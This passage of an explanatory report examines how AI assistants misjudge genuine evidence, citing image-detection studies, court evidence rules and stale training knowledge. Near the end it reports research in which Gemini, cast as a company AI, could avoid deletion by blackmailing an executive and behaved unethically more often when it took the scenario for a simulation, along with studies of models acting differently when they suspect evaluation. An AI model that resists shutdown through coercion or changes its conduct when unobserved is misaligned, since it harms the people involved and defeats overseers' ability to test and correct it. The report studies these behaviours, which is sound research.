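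The draft combines two of the policies for assistants. The assistant would accept evidence until someone gave a specific reason to doubt it, and would then require authentication. It would not change its view of a photograph because a user wrote "this is obviously AI". If the user pointed to an older copy with a different caption, the assistant would need more than the word of the person who posted the picture before relying on it again.

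The kinds of reasons that the committee has in mind are mostly about origin. Its reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- a copy in place of the original file
- gaps in the record of who held the item
- glitches in the sound or its synchronisation
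- known use of AI tools by the party offering the item
- independent evidence that contradicts it

Brinsa counts at most two of the eight as things a person could see or hear in the item itself. Some of the eight would be poor reasons for an assistant to suspect fabrication. A missing original file is suspicious in a lawsuit, where the other side can often be asked for it, but nearly every picture on social media is a copy without metadata.

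Furman also addresses the liar's dividend. Judges can already exclude evidence whose only point is that nothing can be trusted. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance for Canadian judges, who should neither accept a claim of fabrication just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. An Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

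Judges do not always require evidence before letting a lawyer suggest that a video is fake. Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a trial in which the defence asked an agent whether a video could have been manipulated with AI. The court allowed the questions even though the defence lawyer could offer nothing to support the theory.

A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that openly comes from AI, such as a program's comparison of two faces. Such output, if offered without an expert, would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule would presumably cover a chatbot's verdict that a video is a deepfake. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system under similar conditions and whether independent evaluators have had access to it, so an assurance like Grok's "100% sure" would do little to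 meet the standard.

| Rule | Who has to show what | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 901(a) | The side offering an item: enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | In force |
| 901(c) | The challenger: enough for a reasonable person to find AI fabrication. Then the side offering the item: that it is more likely than not authentic | Working draft, not approved |
| 707 | The side offering AI output without an expert: that the output is reliable | Revised after public comment, not advanced |

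Neither proposal is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee postponed both until it could hear from technical experts in the autumn. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

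One reason for the delay is that judges have seen few disputes of this kind. In a survey from January 2026, 15 of 931 federal judges reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Only five of the 15 thought the committee should consider changing the rules, according to Starling Lab (2026). But a count of challenges leaves out forgeries that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings convincing enough to produce an indictment. Nobody has established whether AI was involved. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

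Courts also have protections that assistants lack. Witnesses testify under oath, lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false, and each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. These protections make a low bar like Rule 901(a) safer in court than it would be for anonymous posts. But a judge has to either admit an item or exclude it, while an assistant can tell the user that there is, say, a 40% chance it was fabricated and explain what would change that figure.

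### Genuine evidence without a known origin

Most genuine material has no credentials, and some has an origin that an assistant can't trace. A nurse who photographs an internal memo about patient deaths may remove the metadata because it could identify her. The more dangerous a leak is to the person behind it, the less likely it is to come with a full history. An assistant that counted a missing origin against an item would be most suspicious of evidence from the people who took the greatest risks.

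A newspaper can sometimes vouch for material without revealing its source, as the San Francisco Chronicle did with the photographs of sleeping National Guard troops. The Chronicle knew more about their origin than it printed, and its readers relied on its reputation. An AI assistant can also rely on that reputation, provided the assistant confirms that the newspaper published the photographs.

Brinsa raises a related worry that if courts come to trust a file's recorded history more than the file itself, whoever owns that history will have an unfair advantage. A landlord whose security system signs and logs every video would have better evidence than a tenant with an old phone, even if both recordings were genuine.

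For these reasons, an assistant that can't trace a piece of evidence should keep roughly the same estimate of whether it is genuine. It shouldn't imply that the evidence is fake or end the conversation there. According to Thomson Reuters, the AI Policy Consortium, a joint project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, has published cards for judges with questions about an item's source, who has held it and whether anyone altered it. An assistant could ask users similar questions, such as where they got the file, whether they have the original and whether anyone else was filming. It can't take the answers on trust, but each one may give it something to look up.

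### Authentic items that support a false story

Even a perfect record of origin would establish only that each item is genuine. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours about six news events, using reports that were all true but misleadingly selected. Twelve models accepted more than 65% of the rumours, although no single report established the claim. The models inferred unstated connections between the reports, often with high confidence.

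Asking more models didn't solve the problem, because they tended to draw the same unsupported conclusion. Acceptance stayed above 50% both after a majority vote and when another model reviewed the evidence and the others' reasoning. The models' agreement is like that of ten accounts that share one file, except that the models share an inference rather than a source.

Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks whether any item directly supports the claim and passes its assessment to the model. It raised the accuracy of the models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. An assistant that has traced three photographs to a reputable agency therefore still has to check whether any of them supports the conclusion the user wants to draw.

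## Can assistants tell real images from generated ones by looking?

An assistant that can't trace a photograph to its source may still have to say whether it looks real. How often it calls a real photograph fake depends on how well it distinguishes real images from generated ones (its sensitivity, d′) and on which answer it leans toward (its criterion, c). A developer can shift a model's criterion with a new instruction or cut-off, but that won't make the model better at telling the images apart.

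### Face portraits

Kim and colleagues measured both quantities for 19 models and compared the models with people who had judged the same pictures. The pictures came from 70 real photographs of faces in a public collection. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each wrote a description of every photograph and recreated the portrait from it, which gave 140 generated portraits.

In an earlier experiment, 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 of these portraits, half of them real. The models did nearly the same task. Each model saw four practice portraits with the correct answers, then judged 66 real and 132 generated portraits one at a time. For each portrait, it answered "real" or "AI", rated its confidence from 0 to 100 and gave a one-sentence reason. Kim and colleagues weighted the scores so that real and generated portraits counted equally.

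Researchers tested 14 models in June 2026, and the best did about as well as adults in their twenties, who got 88.5% right. Four weeks later they tested five new releases. Two of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did better than people in their twenties on d′, a measure of how well someone can tell real images from generated ones. The two models scored 3.13 and 3.41, compared with about 2.4 for the people.

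The models' criteria (c) were much less like people's. People's c stayed near zero in every age group, even though their sensitivity fell with age, to a d′ of 0.87 for those in their sixties. The models' c ranged from −1.10 (a strong lean toward "AI") to +1.45 (a stronger lean toward "real").

| Judge | Generated portraits called AI | Real portraits called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
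| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.2% | 16.7% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.3 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 1.1 | +1.45 |
| Adults of all ages | 84.7% | 14.3% | 0.9 to 2.4, by age | about 0 |

Fable 5 caught all 132 generated portraits, but it also called 15 of the 66 real ones AI. To keep z finite, Kim and colleagues added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The hit rate becomes 132.5 ÷ 133, or 99.6%, and the false-alarm rate 15.5 ÷ 67, or 23.1%. Their z values are 2.673 and −0.734, so:

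d′ = 2.673 − (−0.734) = 3.41

c = −½ [2.673 + (−0.734)] = −0.97

With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, the standard model predicts that Fable 5 would make each kind of error about 4% of the time. It would have called about three real portraits AI-generated, instead of 15, and about six generated portraits real, instead of none.

Claude Opus 4.8 recognized only 31.8% of the real photographs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recognized 98.5%. The gap arose because Opus called most images AI, while Llama called almost everything real. The two models had nearly the same sensitivity, or ability to tell real images from generated ones, at about half that of young adults. A test that used only genuine photographs, as the Tow Center's did, would have ranked Llama far above Opus, and a test with only generated images would have reversed the ranking.

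### Practice pictures, confidence and reasons

Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different practice portraits. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the images. Some of this was random variation, which they estimated by running the original prompt again on four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers when the prompt stayed the same and 6.8% when the practice portraits changed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 11.6% and 14.4%, so most of its changes had little to do with the practice portraits.

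Fable 5 was the steadiest model, changing its answer on 11.4% of images, but even its false-alarm rate depended on the practice set. It scored 88.6% overall with the original set and averaged 91.9% with the other five. Even if it caught every generated portrait in those five runs, it must have accepted an average of 83.8% of the real ones to reach 91.9%. Its false-alarm rate therefore averaged at most 16.2% in those runs, so the 22.7% in the table is a relatively bad result for this model.

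The newer models were also better at judging their own reliability. For most of the June models, average confidence differed by less than two points between right and wrong answers. Fable 5 was 9.3 points more confident when it was right, and Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. However, average confidence doesn't show whether a model favors one answer. Fable 5 was slightly underconfident overall, yet it mislabeled more than a fifth of the real portraits as AI-generated.

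The models' stated reasons were a poor guide to whether they were right. The most common reason, given in 49.4% of explanations, was that the face looked too smooth. Compared with their usual accuracy on each type of image, models that mentioned smoothness were right 24 percentage points more often on generated portraits and 78 points less often on real photographs. They mostly mentioned smoothness when they had answered "AI", so the reason largely restated the answer. It still carried a little information, since "AI" answers that cited smoothness were right 12 points more often than those that didn't. Nearly half of the human participants said they had relied on a feeling, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned intuition or uncertainty.

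*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to contradict it. One researcher checked the reasons six older models gave for their verdicts on ten portraits and found no invented flaws, even when the verdict was wrong. A model may correctly observe that someone's skin looks smooth, but makeup and soft light make skin look smooth in real photographs too. The observation is only useful if the model knows how much more common smooth skin is in generated portraits.

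### Screenshots and documents

Models that call many real faces AI can be far more trusting of other material. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TextFake*, collected 10,000 real images full of text, mostly screenshots with some photographs and scans of paper, in 28 languages. They added 10,000 generated images with a similar mix of subjects and asked three general-purpose models whether each image was real or fake:

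| Model | Real images recognized | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.4% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 99% | 50.9% |

Sonnet 4.6, which took both tests, called 16.7% of real portraits AI-generated but only about 1% of real screenshots and documents fake. It separated real from generated images about equally well in both tests, with a d′ of about 2.2 on portraits and 2.3 on screenshots and documents. But its criterion was −0.2 on portraits and about +1.1 on screenshots and documents, meaning it was less inclined to call the latter fake.

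The instructions may explain part of this shift. Kim and colleagues showed the models four solved examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues showed none but listed things to check, such as misshapen letters and inconsistent layouts. Whatever the cause, a model that too often labels real faces as generated may also too often accept generated invoices as real, and an instruction to be less suspicious would make it accept more of them.

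Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on generated pictures of ordinary scenes without text. Sonnet 4.6 identified 87.3% of these as fake and GPT-5.4 identified 93.3%, far higher rates than for generated screenshots and documents. The researchers concluded that text hides the signs of generation. But the comparison included no real photographs of ordinary scenes. The models may have been more likely to call any such picture fake, including real ones.

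Other models differ even more on this kind of material. *SYNCRED-BENCH* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 generated notices, receipts, certificates, news screenshots and similar items, and 450 real ones. False-alarm rates ranged from 0.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79.6% for a small Llama model, but Gemini caught only 12.7% of the forgeries. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best balance, catching 69.5% of forgeries with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%.

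GLM-5V Turbo, from the Chinese company Zhipu, called 59.7% of the forgeries and 39.6% of the real items AI-generated. Its c was almost exactly 0, so it didn't lean toward either answer. It dismissed so many real items because it could barely tell them from forgeries, with a d′ of only 0.5. When Yang and colleagues used the model's confidence ratings to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected just 0.5% of the forgeries.

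The models often treated an official-looking layout as evidence that an item was genuine, and 66.1% of their explanations for accepting a forgery mentioned structured layouts or templates. But a generator that renders text well can copy a template as easily as anything else in the picture.

### Photographs of damaged goods

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people and four models on the kind of photograph that people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Their dataset, SLED-1400, has 200 real photographs and 1,200 generated versions of them from six image generators. They showed each person ten real and ten generated images, and gave the models all 1,400.

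People labeled 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic and missed 34.6% of the generated ones. The models never labeled a real photograph synthetic in 800 decisions, but they detected only 32% to 58% of the generated images. They did worst on images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, detecting 5.9% on average. People detected 48.5% of those, which is no better than guessing.

People had the most trouble with real receipts, calling 51.3% of them synthetic. They pointed to creases, crooked text and odd shapes. One participant wrote that "the receipt is warped, not a clean rectangle", although real receipts warp because they are thin paper. Tan and colleagues had told participants that some of the images might be AI-generated, which may have led participants to treat ordinary imperfections as clues.

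People also noticed things that the models missed. One generated image showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way. This kind of reasoning can catch a forgery, but it can also lead a viewer to dismiss real events that merely seem unlikely.

Tan and colleagues argue that the models can detect more than their verdicts show. They combined each verdict with its confidence rating into a single score, then calculated how often a generated image scored as more synthetic than a real one, a measure called AUC. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 81%, Gemini 3 Pro 78% and GPT-5.1 75%, while people scored 69%. Only Alibaba's Qwen3-VL did worse than people, at 61%.

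For the Gemini models, this is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 57.8% of the generated images and none of the real ones. Without any confidence ratings, it would win every comparison that involved a flagged image and tie the rest:

0.578 + ½ × 0.422 = 0.789

The ratings therefore raised its score by only about two points, from 79% to 81%. Among the images the model called real, its ratings barely distinguished forgeries from photographs, so lowering its threshold for calling an image fake would have caught few more forgeries without also dismissing real photographs. A finer scale might have revealed more, since the models gave nearly all their answers a 6 or 7 out of 7. The argument works better for GPT-5.1, whose ratings raised its score from 66% to 75%.

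The models also tended to miss the same images, much as assistants shared mistakes in Full Fact's trial. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the generated images. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only about 10%.

### Video

A detector can also have a low false-alarm rate without being able to tell real videos from generated ones. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) pairs genuine videos with generated ones that human reviewers took for real. BusterX++, a specialized detector, labelled 5.1% of the genuine videos fake but only 3.9% of the generated ones, which is slightly worse than chance. Gemini was also less accurate on these convincing fakes than on other generated videos, without a comparable drop in accuracy on the genuine ones.

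None of these experiments tested sound recordings, so their error rates don't show how an assistant would judge a leaked phone call.

### Poor sensitivity or a misplaced threshold?

The signal detection formulas allow a rough estimate of how many false alarms come from each cause. If a judge keeps the same d′ but moves to a criterion of 0, the false alarms that remain are due to limited sensitivity:

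| Judge | Material | Real items called fake | Expected at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Portraits | 68% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Portraits | 23% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portraits | 17% | 13% |
| GLM-5V Turbo | Notices, receipts, screenshots | 40% | 40% |
| People | Photographs of damaged goods and receipts | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screenshots and documents | 1% | 12% |

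A misplaced threshold explains most of Fable 5's false alarms but none of GLM-5V Turbo's. A neutral threshold (a criterion of 0) would remove more than half of Opus 4.8's false alarms, but the model would still dismiss a quarter of real portraits. Sonnet 4.6 would dismiss many more real documents at a neutral threshold than it does now. A neutral threshold minimizes errors only when half of the items are fabricated, so it is not always the best choice.

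These estimates assume that a model's impressions of real and generated images follow normal curves of equal width. Tan and colleagues' results show that this assumption can fail. With the same correction for extreme rates, Gemini 3 Flash's hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 3, which would give an AUC of about 98% if the assumption held, but the measured AUC was 81%.

Salamon and colleagues' experiment offers another way to separate the two causes. They showed models a real portrait next to a generated one and asked which was generated. Exactly one of the two is generated, so a lean toward "real" or "AI" doesn't matter. In theory, judges should do better with pairs than with single images. Three GPT models improved by 3 to 5 percentage points, although the gain for the best of them wasn't statistically significant. The other three models got worse, with Gemini 2.5 falling from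 62.6% to 45.5%, below chance, so a bad threshold can't have been the main obstacle for those three.

As assistants have become better at telling real images from generated ones, the threshold at which they call an image generated has become more important. Fable 5 is better than young adults at telling real portraits from generated ones, yet it dismissed more real portraits as generated than the average adult did.

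### Compressed, cropped and captioned pictures

Kim and colleagues tested the models on clean, uniform portraits without captions. The generated portraits dated from July 2025, and images from newer generators may be harder to detect. The real photographs came from a public collection that some models may have seen in training, which could have made them easier to recognize as real. If either is true, the models would do worse on a new picture from social media than they did in this test.

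Degraded images are harder to judge. *REALIS* (2026) reports that the average AUC of general-purpose models fell from 0.73 on clean images to 0.59 on distorted ones, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC doesn't depend on where a judge sets the threshold for calling an image generated, so the drop means the models got worse at telling real images from generated ones.

Processing can also shift the threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested this with DFFreq, a specialized detector that looks for patterns in an image's fine detail. It labeled 0.4% of real images fake when they were unaltered, and 98.8% after random noise was added. After heavier JPEG compression, the kind websites use to shrink pictures, it labeled every image real, including the forgeries.

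Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured smaller shifts of this kind in real photographs in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* They began with a simple detector, built on a model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers. It scored a picture by whether its numbers were closer to those for "an AI-generated image" or "a real image". Saving the same photographs at different sizes and in different formats typically moved this score by about 0.9 standard deviations. A shift of that size toward "generated" would raise the share of real photographs a detector wrongly flags from 5% to about 23%. Real screenshots, document pages, paintings and computer graphics also scored as more "generated" than real photographs did. The researchers' finished method uses many pairs of descriptions and subtracts the shifts measured on real images, which reduced the effect of size and format to about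 0.13 standard deviations.

DFFreq and both of Xu and colleagues' detectors are specialized tools, so chat assistants may react differently. Yang and colleagues tested chat models on forgeries that imitated different kinds of wear. The models detected forgeries that looked like photographs of a screen about 11 percentage points less often than clean forgeries, and those that looked cropped about 10 points less often. They detected forgeries that looked like faxes 9 points more often than clean ones. If fax marks also make models more likely to flag real documents, they would be more likely to dismiss a genuine leaked fax than a clean copy of the same page.

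Outside the laboratory, an assistant usually has more than the picture to consider. The user may supply a caption, name a public figure or describe an event the model has never heard of. Grok rejected Netanyahu's café video partly for lack of news reports, and GPT-5 rejected a genuine photograph from Gaza after a failed search. A model that could perfectly tell real images from generated ones could still make these mistakes if it gave missing news reports or a failed search more weight than the image.

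## Why assistants disbelieve genuine evidence

An assistant may reject genuine evidence for reasons that have little to do with how the evidence looks. Its knowledge may be out of date, and it may skip the web search that would correct it or ignore the results. It may distrust a whole genre of news, suspect that the user is testing it, or adopt someone else's suspicion. Experiments support some of these explanations, but others are based on a few reported conversations.

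### Outdated beliefs

A true report of a recent event can conflict with much of what a model learned before its training cutoff, and models often doubt such reports. In Zhang and Stadie's test, models called 20% to 68% of genuine recent passages fabricated. The prompts gave the date, so not knowing what year it was can't explain all of these errors.

Telling a model the date may also change less than one would expect. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) that a model can have two different current years at once, one that it gives when asked and another that shows in its verb tenses. Given the words "In 1960 there", a model will probably continue with "was". The model's *associative* year is the first year for which present and future verbs become more probable than past ones. In 13 base models, which had not yet been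 trained as assistants, this year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff.

The researchers then used the system prompt to tell a small open model, OLMo 2, what year it was, testing each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, always stated the right year, and its tenses matched 53.3% of the time. Editing a model's weights could move either the stated year or the year implied by its tenses to roughly the right place, but no single edit moved both.

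This could explain why a model may state the date correctly and still treat this year's news as fiction. The link is only suspected, though, because choosing a verb is a different task from judging a news report. Most of the 351 years were also decades or centuries away from the training data, while an assistant usually has to adjust by a year or two.

A training cutoff doesn't force a model to deny later events, since at least some models can say they don't know instead. *LLMLagBench* asked each model 1,713 questions about news events and told it to answer "I don't know" if it didn't. For events after the cutoff, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In those refusals, the models admitted ignorance and did not call the event false.

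Models may also misjudge how old their knowledge is. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but it answered questions about events through late 2024 well. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, while OpenAI states July 2024 and the benchmark's estimate was September 2023. A model that guessed today's date from such a mistaken cutoff could be years too early, and a real article would then seem to have a future date.

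Even a model with accurate information about its cutoff should allow for many changes since then. Suppose that 10% of large companies replace their chief executive each year. Two years after the cutoff, 19% of the chief executives' names in the model's training data would be out of date (1 − 0.9²). If a user then showed the model an article about a new chief executive, and such an article was 20 times more likely to appear if the change had happened than if it hadn't, the probability of the change would rise from 19% to 82%. A model that dismisses the article because its training data gives another name fails to account for the time since its cutoff.

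### Failing to search

An assistant could correct many of these beliefs by searching the web. Wired attributed ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture to the model's September 2024 cutoff. CJR disagreed, because ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days after the raid. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the difference probably came from whether ChatGPT searched the web.

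Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. Automated routing systems use the wording and context of a question to decide whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how these systems work. A system may wrongly treat the training data as sufficient. That mistake is especially easy to make about an unexpected event, because nothing in the training data suggests that the answer has changed.

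CJR's explanation is plausible, but it rests on observations of one news event, not an experiment. ChatGPT also had much more coverage to find by the time it answered correctly. Perplexity admitted that it had flagged the question as likely fraud, which is better evidence that routing can go wrong because it comes from the company itself.

### Searching without reading

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied what happens when a model does search. They collected the outdated and current values of 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any model they tested. The facts concerned drug labels, company finances, athletes' clubs, deaths, senior executives and chemical classifications.

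The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search. In one test they told it the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March.

Luna searched whenever it could when asked about these facts, so failing to search was not the problem. Among the claims it was willing to judge, searching raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 97.5%. But in 53.6% of the tests with search, it opened no page and relied on snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows with each result.

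Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six setups of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same ten search results for each fact. The page with the right answer was always among them. Models that relied on snippets gave outdated answers more often than models that opened a page:

| What the model did with the results | Outdated answers | Citations that contradicted the answer |
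|---|---|---|
| Read only the snippets | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The gap was widest for athletes who had changed clubs. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of answers based on snippets alone were outdated, compared with 2.1% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. The new club appeared in at least one snippet for 72% of the athletes, but the old club appeared for 70%, so the snippets often supported both answers.

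These comparisons don't prove that skipping the page caused the errors. Qwen3 8B, the least accurate model on direct questions, also relied on snippets most often, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. In a second experiment, the researchers tested the cause more directly by asking three models whether each of 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026 still played for the old one. The table shows how often the models wrongly agreed. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

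| What the model had | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma and gpt-oss made almost no errors once the page was in the prompt, so many of their earlier errors came from not reading the right page. Gemma had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures. Qwen still made eight errors with the page in the prompt, and it did worse with evidence than without. It may have been rejecting or declining to confirm nearly every claim until it saw the old club's name in the material.

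Walters and colleagues examined the internal processing of models to see why they still fail when the prompt includes the right page. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens estimates which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The prompt listed four statements about an athlete, one of which gave an outdated club, and asked which club he played for. A second version added his current Wikipedia page.

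In one example, the footballer Anthony Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Near Qwen's final layer, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0, and Qwen answered correctly. When Qwen failed on other players, the new club typically scored higher than the old one early in the upper layers but lower in the final layers. The same thing happened in gpt-oss. In Gemma's failures, the old club scored higher throughout.

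In all three models, the page raised the new club's score even when the final answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. The old club's score also fell much less in those cases. In Gemma, it dropped by an average of 21.2 when the model updated its answer but only 0.5 when it didn't. A model can therefore take in new evidence and still give the old answer.

These measurements describe the failure but don't establish its cause, and they cover only nine failures for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The prompt also stated the old club as fact. The models may have given the old answer because they followed that statement instead of the page, not because their training data were out of date.

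The experiments show that models sometimes fail to use evidence they have found, but the experiments measured outdated answers, not whether models called evidence fake. Luna, for example, was never shown an article about Enrique Lores, so it had no opportunity to call one a forgery. The same weakness may lead assistants to call genuine articles fabricated, but that is still a guess.

### Distrust of entertainment news

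Some models doubt old celebrity stories, which out-of-date knowledge can't explain. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Huiqian Lai tested four models on genuine articles from GossipCop, part of a news dataset published in 2020. Lai gave the models only the text of each article and asked whether it was real or fake. Lai compared gossip, such as a report that Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom were on holiday together, with hard news from the same collection, such as the toxicology report on the musician Prince.

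| Model | Genuine entertainment news called fake | Genuine hard news called fake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The experiment found a gap in two models and almost none in the other two, so the gap isn't inevitable. Its cause is less clear. To test whether the gossipy style was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles as sober hard news. DeepSeek called five of the originals and five of the rewrites fake, correcting three errors but making three new ones. GPT-5.2 called 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites fake.

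Style alone therefore seems a poor explanation. But the rewriting also shortened the articles by about 40% and removed many of the names, which may have made true stories look less credible and so hidden some benefit from the change in style.

Lai also read the models' reasons for 85 of these false dismissals. In 34% of cases, the model treated a claim about someone's private life, such as a romance or a family quarrel, as impossible to verify. In another 25% it treated entertainment journalism in general as unreliable, and in 7% it did both. The remaining 34% fit neither pattern. The first reason is mistaken because a claim that is hard to check can still be true. Entertainment reporters often have good sources for claims about private lives, including interviews, court filings and celebrities' representatives.

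These reasons are only clues to the cause, because one person coded them from a convenience sample and a model's stated reason may just restate its verdict, as Kim and colleagues found with faces that looked "too smooth". Chance also played a part. When Lai repeated the same prompt for the 249 entertainment articles DeepSeek had labeled fake, the model changed its answer on 94.

DeepSeek leaned toward calling entertainment articles real. Lai found that it caught only 51.3% of the fabricated ones, which, combined with its 17.5% false-alarm rate, gives a d′ of about 0.97 and a c of about +0.45. With a neutral criterion, it would have dismissed about 31% of the genuine articles. Its main problem with gossip was that it had trouble telling true stories from invented ones. Comparable results on fabricated hard news would show whether it judges that genre better or just trusts it more.

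### Suspicion of being tested

Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of trying to trick it, and another user found similar suspicion in February 2026. When the user asked Gemini 3 Pro ordinary questions about current affairs, the model treated search results from 2026 as satire, a simulation or a test in its reasoning. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so suspicion in a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to a false dismissal.

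Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied similar reasoning in artificial scenarios, including one where Gemini plays a company's AI system that could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. When Gemini's reasoning clearly treated a scenario as unreal, it usually identified the scenario as a trap, a safety test, a puzzle or a simulation. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation. The researchers stress that they have no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour.

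Gemini was right to find these scenarios artificial, so they aren't examples of false suspicion, but they suggest that the effect of suspicion depends on what a model thinks is going on. A model may reject a genuine article if it thinks the article is a trap, but play along if it thinks the article is part of a simulation. Playing along would explain why Gemini 3 gave ordinary editing suggestions on a newsletter it had taken for fiction.

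Models do show false suspicion when researchers ask them about real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed six models transcripts of coding sessions that users had shared and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. On average, the models answered "evaluation" about half the time. Models could still tell the two apart fairly well. Across 12 models and a wider set of transcripts, they scored a real evaluation as more test-like than a real conversation 76% to 89% of the time. As with fake images, a model can rank transcripts well and still label too many real ones as tests.

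Part of the suspicion came from the style of the AI's replies rather than the user's actions. Li and colleagues compared the original replies in these sessions with replies that the judging models wrote to the same messages. Replies by two GPT models raised the average score for "evaluation" by about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replies by Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by only 0.08. Li and colleagues also warn that asking models about evaluations may make them more likely to answer "evaluation", so they may be less suspicious when nobody asks.

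Reassurance from the developer may not remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models still put the chance that they were in an evaluation at 15% to 55%, even when the system prompt said they were in real use. Some of that doubt was justified, because they were in an experiment.

One conjecture is that models become suspicious because developers train them to resist manipulation. Attackers often try to convince a model of something strange about its situation, or hide instructions in a web page it will read. A model that learns to distrust such material might also distrust a real article with surprising news. Developers have some reason to encourage this distrust. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that Beam, a language model, sometimes says that a user is trying to jailbreak it (talk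 it out of its safety rules), and suggests that this may help the model resist.

Other evidence suggests that suspicion can develop without such training. Li and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model began reasoning about tests after training meant only to improve its abilities. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model, in which the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models spend much of their training on artificial tasks, so they may learn that most situations are artificial.

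Suspicion may also result from outdated beliefs rather than being a separate cause. A model convinced that it is 2024 could naturally explain an article from 2025 as a test or a trick. This fits Karpathy's case, in which Gemini accepted the date once it could search. The idea that training to resist manipulation causes the suspicion is still a guess. To test it, researchers would need to compare how versions of a model with and without that training respond to the same genuine evidence.

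### The wording of the question

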